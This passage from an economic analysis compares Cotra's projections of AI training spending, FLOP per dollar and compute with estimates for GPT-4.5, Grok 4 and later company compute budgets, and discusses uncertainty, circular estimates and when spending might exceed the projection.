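|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Chip-hours | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Chip-hours | Utilization | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Separate evidence | Chip-hours | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Separate evidence | Compute | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

GPT-4.5 belongs in the last two rows. Epoch AI estimated the size of its cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. Uncertainty about that size accounts for half of the variance in the cost estimate. Uncertainty about the hourly price accounts for 28 percent, and uncertainty about the length of the run accounts for 22 percent.

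With GPT-4.5's compute held at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the 80 percent interval for cost puts spending between −0.48 and +0.08 OOM and FLOP per dollar between +0.60 and +0.04. Because compute is fixed, higher spending implies lower FLOP per dollar. The 2024 shortfall in spending is likely but unproven, since its range includes zero, and an excess in FLOP per dollar is a little more certain, since its range stays just above zero.

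Grok 4's errors probably behave more like those in the first rows. Epoch AI based both its FLOP and chip-hour estimates largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". If both estimates are wrong by the same factor, the whole error is in spending. Lowering utilization from the doubtful 57 percent to 40 percent instead reduces FLOP per dollar to +0.32, whichever estimate is wrong. If the chip-hours are right, spending stays at −0.38 and compute drops to −0.06. If the compute is right, spending rises to −0.23 and compute stays at +0.10.

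Price matters less, because Epoch AI's range for Grok 4, $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, is only 0.06 OOM wide. Its ownership-based estimate has a wider range for electricity, 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the run's 310 million kilowatt-hours would cost $25 million to $62 million, and the upper end would raise the total by only about 5 percent.

A rough calculation can combine these errors. It assumes that utilization was between 30 and 60 percent, that a chip-hour cost between $1.50 and $3.00, and that the chip-hour estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Treating these as independent 80 percent ranges, centered on their geometric midpoints, gives the following result for Grok 4.

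| Gap | Middle value (OOM) | 80 percent range (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | −0.35 | −0.58 to −0.12 |
| FLOP per dollar | +0.32 | +0.11 to +0.53 |
| Compute | −0.03 | −0.26 to +0.20 |

The input ranges are partly judgment, and the factor of 1.5 has no source because Epoch AI gives no range for the chip-hours. Still, the spending and price-performance parts both keep their signs across the 80 percent range, while the total could easily be positive or negative. Errors in price cancel when the parts are added, so the range for compute is narrower than it would be if the parts' errors were independent.

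Two calculations show how large an error would have to be to change the result. With the price unchanged, xAI would have needed about 590 million H100-hours, 2.4 times the estimate, to spend $1 billion. With the chip-hours and price unchanged, Grok 4's FLOP per dollar would match Cotra's projection only if utilization averaged 19 percent of the 16-bit peak. That would be low for a large pretraining run on H100s, though not impossible for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning.

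### When the answer is already in the inputs

A split can also be uninformative even when its arithmetic is correct. If someone estimates compute by multiplying a budget by an assumed FLOP per dollar, dividing that compute by the same budget gives back the assumed FLOP per dollar.

Suppose, for example, that GPT-4.5's cost of $330 million were known but there were no evidence about its compute. At Cotra's projected 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2024, the run would come to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the split would show no error in her hardware forecast. At Grok 4's 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, it would come to 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and her hardware forecast would appear to be 0.60 OOM too low. The spending gap is −0.21 OOM in both cases, so the price-performance gap depends entirely on which FLOP-per-dollar figure the analyst assumes.

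Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made estimates of this kind in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to compare the growth of OpenAI's compute with the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. They took figures for OpenAI's research and development spending on compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted the dollars into FLOP by applying Cottier and colleagues' method in reverse. They acknowledge in a footnote that this "involves guesswork" about the chips, utilization and prices.

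This approach is reasonable for their purpose because the growth rate of compute stays the same if the assumed FLOP per dollar is wrong by the same factor every year. But it would be a mistake to use their figures to test Cotra's hardware forecast. The figures also cover all of OpenAI's research and development, not a single training run. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that converts a path of future spending into compute by assuming that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so its output is also unsuitable for testing that forecast.

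The error can also run in the other direction. For GPT-4o and several smaller OpenAI models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP first and then derived a rental cost from standard assumptions about utilization and price. Its estimate for GPT-4o ranges from 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a fixed FLOP per dollar, the cost is uncertain by the same factor of five, while FLOP per dollar misleadingly appears certain. Grok 3's $290 million has the same problem. A split against the 2024 projection would give +0.60 OOM for FLOP per dollar, but that only repeats Grok 4's value.

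The 2026 ceiling is also partly circular. Its compute and cost both come from the same number of chip-hours, so the +0.20 for FLOP per dollar follows entirely from the assumed 40 percent utilization and $2 price, and would be the same for a run a tenth of the size.

Spending can also be calculated as a remainder. *Transformative AI and Compute* warns against using Moore's law to explain part of the growth in AI compute and attributing the rest to higher spending, because the switch from CPUs to GPUs also increased the compute a dollar could buy. For Grok 4, dividing 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Cotra's 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar would imply a cost of $1.25 billion. That would put spending 0.10 OOM above her forecast, whereas the evidence about chip-hours and prices puts it 0.38 OOM below.

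A simple test for circularity is to halve the compute estimate and redo the calculation. If the cost also halves and FLOP per dollar doesn't change, the split can't be used to test the hardware forecast. Testing the forecast requires a price that someone paid or quoted, plus either evidence about utilization or separate estimates of compute and chip-hours.

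## Comparing growth rates, and what changes after 2025

Spending on the largest run of 2025 was 0.38 OOM below Cotra's projection, even though comparing growth rates suggests that developers spent more than she projected. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while her projected spending grows only 1.88-fold a year from the end of 2021 to the end of 2025.

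### How growth and level come apart

A growth rate leaves out the starting point. The gap in a later year is the gap at the start plus whatever the difference in growth has added since:

gap after t years = starting gap + t × (log of actual yearly growth − log of projected yearly growth)

Cottier and colleagues extend their 2.4-fold annual trend and expect the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Cotra's projection grows more slowly but reaches $1 billion two years earlier because it starts from $80 million at the end of 2021. GPT-4 finished training eight months after that starting date and cost $40 million by Cottier and colleagues' accounting.

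The table compares yearly growth over two periods, using the record runs and the 2020-dollar costs from the earlier sections. GPT-3's cost is the $4.6 million that one of the tournament's forecasters cited.

| Period | Series | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | Cotra's projection | 2.19× | 1.32× | 2.89× |
| 2020 to 2025 | GPT-3 to Grok 4, rental | 2.46× | 1.77× | 4.37× |
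| 2022 to 2025 | Cotra's projection | 1.88× | 1.32× | 2.48× |
| 2022 to 2025 | GPT-4 to Grok 4, rental | 1.83× | 1.57× | 2.88× |
| 2022 to 2025 | GPT-4 to Grok 4, amortized | 2.30× | 1.25× | 2.88× |

Projected and actual growth rates differ most in the compute column for 2020 to 2025. Compute grew 4.37-fold per year instead of the projected 2.89-fold, a difference of 0.90 OOM over five years. Most of this extra growth was catching up, because GPT-3 used 0.80 OOM less compute than Cotra projected for the end of 2020. Grok 4 ended up only 0.10 OOM above the projection.

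Spending grew faster than projected when measured from GPT-3 and slightly slower when measured from GPT-4, although it was below the projection at all three dates. The 2020 starting point is uncertain. Cotra thought private runs might already have cost up to $8 million, and from that figure spending would have grown 2.20-fold a year, almost exactly the rate she projected.

The last two rows show the effect of the cost basis. At rental prices, spending grew a little more slowly than projected and FLOP per dollar grew faster. At amortized cost, spending grew faster than projected and FLOP per dollar grew more slowly. The results differ because GPT-4's rental estimate is twice its amortized estimate, while Grok 4's two estimates are equal. The 2.4-fold trend is also an amortized rate, and it includes models other than the record holders, so it is a poor test of Cotra's rental-based projection.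 It may still be a reasonable guide to where spending is heading.

### Two published scorecards

Both published attempts to score these forecasts compare growth rates. John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's takeoff model, which Astral Codex Ten later used for its own retrospective, replaced the model's inputs with newer estimates from Epoch AI. Crox has spending growing about 2.5-fold a year, hardware becoming 35 to 60 percent more cost-effective, and training compute growing 4- to 5-fold. The first two figures don't quite multiply to the third:

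2.5 × 1.35 = 3.4

2.5 × 1.60 = 4.0

Only the most optimistic hardware figure reaches even the bottom of the compute range. Crox pointed out in a footnote that a 35 percent hardware gain doesn't fit Epoch AI's headline growth rates of 2.6-fold a year for spending and 4.6-fold a year for compute. Those rates would require FLOP per dollar to grow 1.77-fold a year, which is 1.31 times the 1.35-fold growth that a 35 percent gain provides.

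The unexplained remainder is 0.12 OOM a year, or 0.59 OOM over five years, which is more than either the spending or the price-performance part of Grok 4's gap. Some of it could be real progress from better utilization and shorter number formats, and some probably comes from fitting the trends to different models and years. Longer runs can't explain it, since they cost proportionally more. Assigning the whole remainder to spending would raise estimated spending growth from 2.6-fold to 3.4-fold a year.

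Scott Alexander's scorecard in Astral Codex Ten treats the length of training runs as a third factor, alongside spending on chips and FLOP per dollar. Together the three make raw compute grow 3.6-fold a year. He also gives 3.6 as the annual growth Cotra and Davidson expected in effective compute. Dividing that by the 1.3 they expected from algorithms leaves about 2.8 for raw compute, close to the 2.89 in the table.

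Raw compute therefore grew about 1.3 times as fast each year as the forecasters expected. Alexander judges that their forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were both close, so in his accounting longer training runs have to explain most of the difference. The increase in run length is large enough to do so. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval: 1.3 to 1.5). Alexander thinks the forecasters' main error was about algorithmic progress, which raw compute does not include.

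Alexander's favourable verdict on spending doesn't apply to the cost of a single run. Cotra's $1 billion was for a whole run, however long it took, so a fair comparison multiplies Alexander's spending and run-length factors together. If FLOP per dollar grew 30 to 35 percent a year, his 3.6-fold annual growth in compute implies that the cost of a run grew about 2.7-fold a year, faster than the 2.19-fold a year Cotra projected from 2020 to 2025.

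So growth-based scorecards can support the claim that spending grew faster than projected, if run length counts as spending. They can't show that spending ever exceeded the projected level, and the dollar estimates for 2022 to 2025 suggest that it didn't.

### From a company's budget to its largest run

Whether it rises above the projection now depends on how much AI companies spend on compute and what fraction of that goes to one run:

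spending on the largest run = company compute budget × share given to that run

OpenAI's budget was about $6.8 billion in 2024. Epoch AI calculates this from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and research compute that OpenAI was writing off at $1 billion a year over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, so research compute comes to $2 billion, and research and development, including training, to $5 billion. The reports came from investor documents of September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were still projections.

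Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI's budget was about $16 billion in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The budget therefore grew 2.4-fold in 2025 and was due to grow 3.1-fold in 2026. Anthropic started from much less, $433 million in 2023, and spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that spending grew about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

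GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $390 million, which was 5.7 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget and 7.8 percent of the part spent on research and development. The 80 percent interval for its cost is equivalent to 4 to 15 percent of that research and development part. If OpenAI was spreading its research compute over three years instead of two, the 7.8 percent estimate drops to 6.5 percent.

Cotra assumed that a whole project would cost about five times as much as its final run. OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 cost 13 times as much as GPT-4.5. At first sight, she seems to have expected companies to concentrate their spending on final runs far more than OpenAI did.

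Cotra's ratio, however, covers one project and includes salaries and data, while OpenAI's covers a year of compute for all its projects, including GPT-4o, the o-series reasoning models and the video generator Sora, and excludes salaries. Cottier and colleagues offer a closer comparison. They estimate a factor of 2.2 for experiments and a staff share of 29 to 49 percent, which together imply that a project costs roughly 3.1 to 4.3 times as much as its final run, not far from Cotra's five. Those estimates cover GPT-4 and similar or earlier models, and experiments may have become more expensive since. Still, Cotra's assumption about a single project looks reasonable, and OpenAI's low share seems to come largely from running many projects at once.

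It is less clear whether the share falls as companies grow. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, so any strong effect of size should be visible. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, but that is a lower bound because the budget still includes Hailuo's experiments. A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what already works, but of the two smaller companies, only MiniMax fits that idea.

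These are shares of dollars, which is the right measure for projecting spending. Failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs make experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of the operations performed is higher.

### The slowdown that Cotra projected

From 2026 onwards, Cotra's projected spending grows only 1.41-fold a year. Company budgets have shown no such slowdown, so a company needs to commit a shrinking share of its budget to match her projection, as the next table shows for OpenAI. The table uses her projection converted to 2023 dollars, which slightly understates the share needed in 2026.

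| Year | OpenAI's compute budget | Projected largest run | Share needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $0.63 billion | 9.2% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $1.18 billion | 7.4% |
| 2026 (expected) | $50 billion | $1.66 billion | 3.3% |

GPT-4.5's 5.7 percent share of OpenAI's 2024 budget was too small to match the projection. The same share of the 2026 budget would be about $2.9 billion, or 0.24 OOM above that year's projection, so OpenAI could cut the share by two fifths and still match it.

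Anthropic would need a larger share, just under 6 percent of its estimated 2026 compute spending, to match Cotra's figure for that year. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Adding nearly $10 billion for the third quarter and assuming the same for the fourth gives about $29 billion for the year.

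### The case that spending will exceed the projection

The strongest evidence is the size of the budgets. If they keep tripling each year while the projection grows 1.41-fold, the largest run's share of the budget would have to fall by more than half every year to keep spending at the projected level. The share would have to drop from the 3.3 percent in the table to about 0.7 percent by 2028. A company might make a cut that large in one year, but it is hard to see why it would keep doing so if large runs still produce better models.

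The money seems to be available, too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest developers plan to build infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, almost all of it on computing. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, 1.75 times the company's annualized third-quarter spending. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data-center capacity will grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year if it reached 12 GW by the end of 2027.

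Serving customers doesn't always leave a smaller share of compute spending for research. At Anthropic, it took at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with 44 percent a year earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, up from $1.20 billion. The company doesn't separate training from its own use of Claude, so an unknown part of that increase went to employees using the product.

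Reinforcement learning could also raise the cost of a given amount of compute. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text, 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. At the geometric midpoints of the main-text ranges, 10 and 23 percent, an operation in reinforcement learning costs 2.3 times as much as one in pretraining. If half of a run's operations were reinforcement learning, the run would cost 1.65 times as much as a pretraining-only run of the same size. This would add 0.22 OOM to spending and subtract 0.22 OOM from FLOP per dollar.

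Higher chip rents have the same effect. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose around 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which would shift 0.11 OOM from FLOP per dollar to spending for any developer that rents at the new price.

### The case that it will stay below

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It may also have cost less to train, though this is less certain because it used more reinforcement learning. If it did, its share of that spending was below 4.3 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expects GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-6 could do so and still cost far less than projected. GPT-4.5 cost about $330 million in 2020 dollars, and the projection for the end of 2026 is $1.41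 billion.

AI companies have to divide a limited supply of chips between research and customers. At OpenAI, research and development fell from 74 percent of the compute budget in 2024 to about 56 percent in 2025, if the $9 billion projection for research and development and the reported $16 billion total are both right. At Anthropic, the share rose. But Anthropic then ran short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and bought $5 billion of short-term computing to meet customer demand, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times.

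Training and serving users sometimes compete for hours on the same chips. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of the million Amazon chips running Claude were serving users. Anthropic trained models on some of them in the evening and paused the runs during the day, when demand was higher. Training in quiet hours can be cheap for the company, but a run that stops every morning takes longer to finish.

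A single huge run also takes chips away from other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI would have had to dedicate around half of its roughly 500,000 GPUs for three months to train one model with 10²⁷ FLOP. He calls that "pretty irresponsible", because the company needs the chips for users and experiments. The argument was sound for a fleet of that size, but OpenAI's fleet has grown since. At 40 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, such a run would take about 325,000 H100s for three months, which is 65 percent of 500,000 chips but only 19 percent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

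Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. GPT-4.5 probably trained for about four months, so extending a run of its size to nine months would slightly more than double its cost. Once runs reach the limit, developers can raise spending on a run only by using more chips or more expensive ones. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would have to expand their clusters faster to maintain that growth rate.

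### When the lines might cross

Grok 4 cost about $420 million in 2020 dollars. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year from the end of 2025, it will reach about $1.0 billion at the end of 2026, still below the projected $1.41 billion. It will pass the projection in the second half of 2027 and end that year at $2.4 billion, compared with a projected $2.0 billion. At the slower 1.83-fold annual rate seen between GPT-4 and Grok 4, it won't pass the projection until 2029.

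A company that gave one training run the same share of its budget as OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 could have exceeded Cotra's spending projection in 2026, but nobody has published evidence of such a run. Spending on a single run will probably exceed the projection before the end of the decade, mainly because Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025 and growth in company budgets sped up instead. This forecast is most likely to be wrong if developers keep finding better uses for compute than one very large run, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

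The budgets can't triple indefinitely either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20 percent and grows by a third each year, it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. AI companies and cloud providers were already heading for capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. A slowdown like the one Cotra projected for 2026 may therefore come a few years later and from a much higher level.

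The growth rate matters more than the starting gap in a long forecast. Epoch AI's earlier study of training costs followed Cotra in using $233 billion, about 1 percent of American GDP in 2021, as the threshold for the most expensive run. Her projection reaches it around 2041. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4 would reach it in 2033, and starting 0.38 OOM below her projection delays that by only one year. But if a $233 billion run took 5.7 percent of a company's compute budget, as GPT-4.5 did, that budget would have to be about $4 trillion. Even at Cotra's one fifth, it would have to be more than $1.1 trillion.
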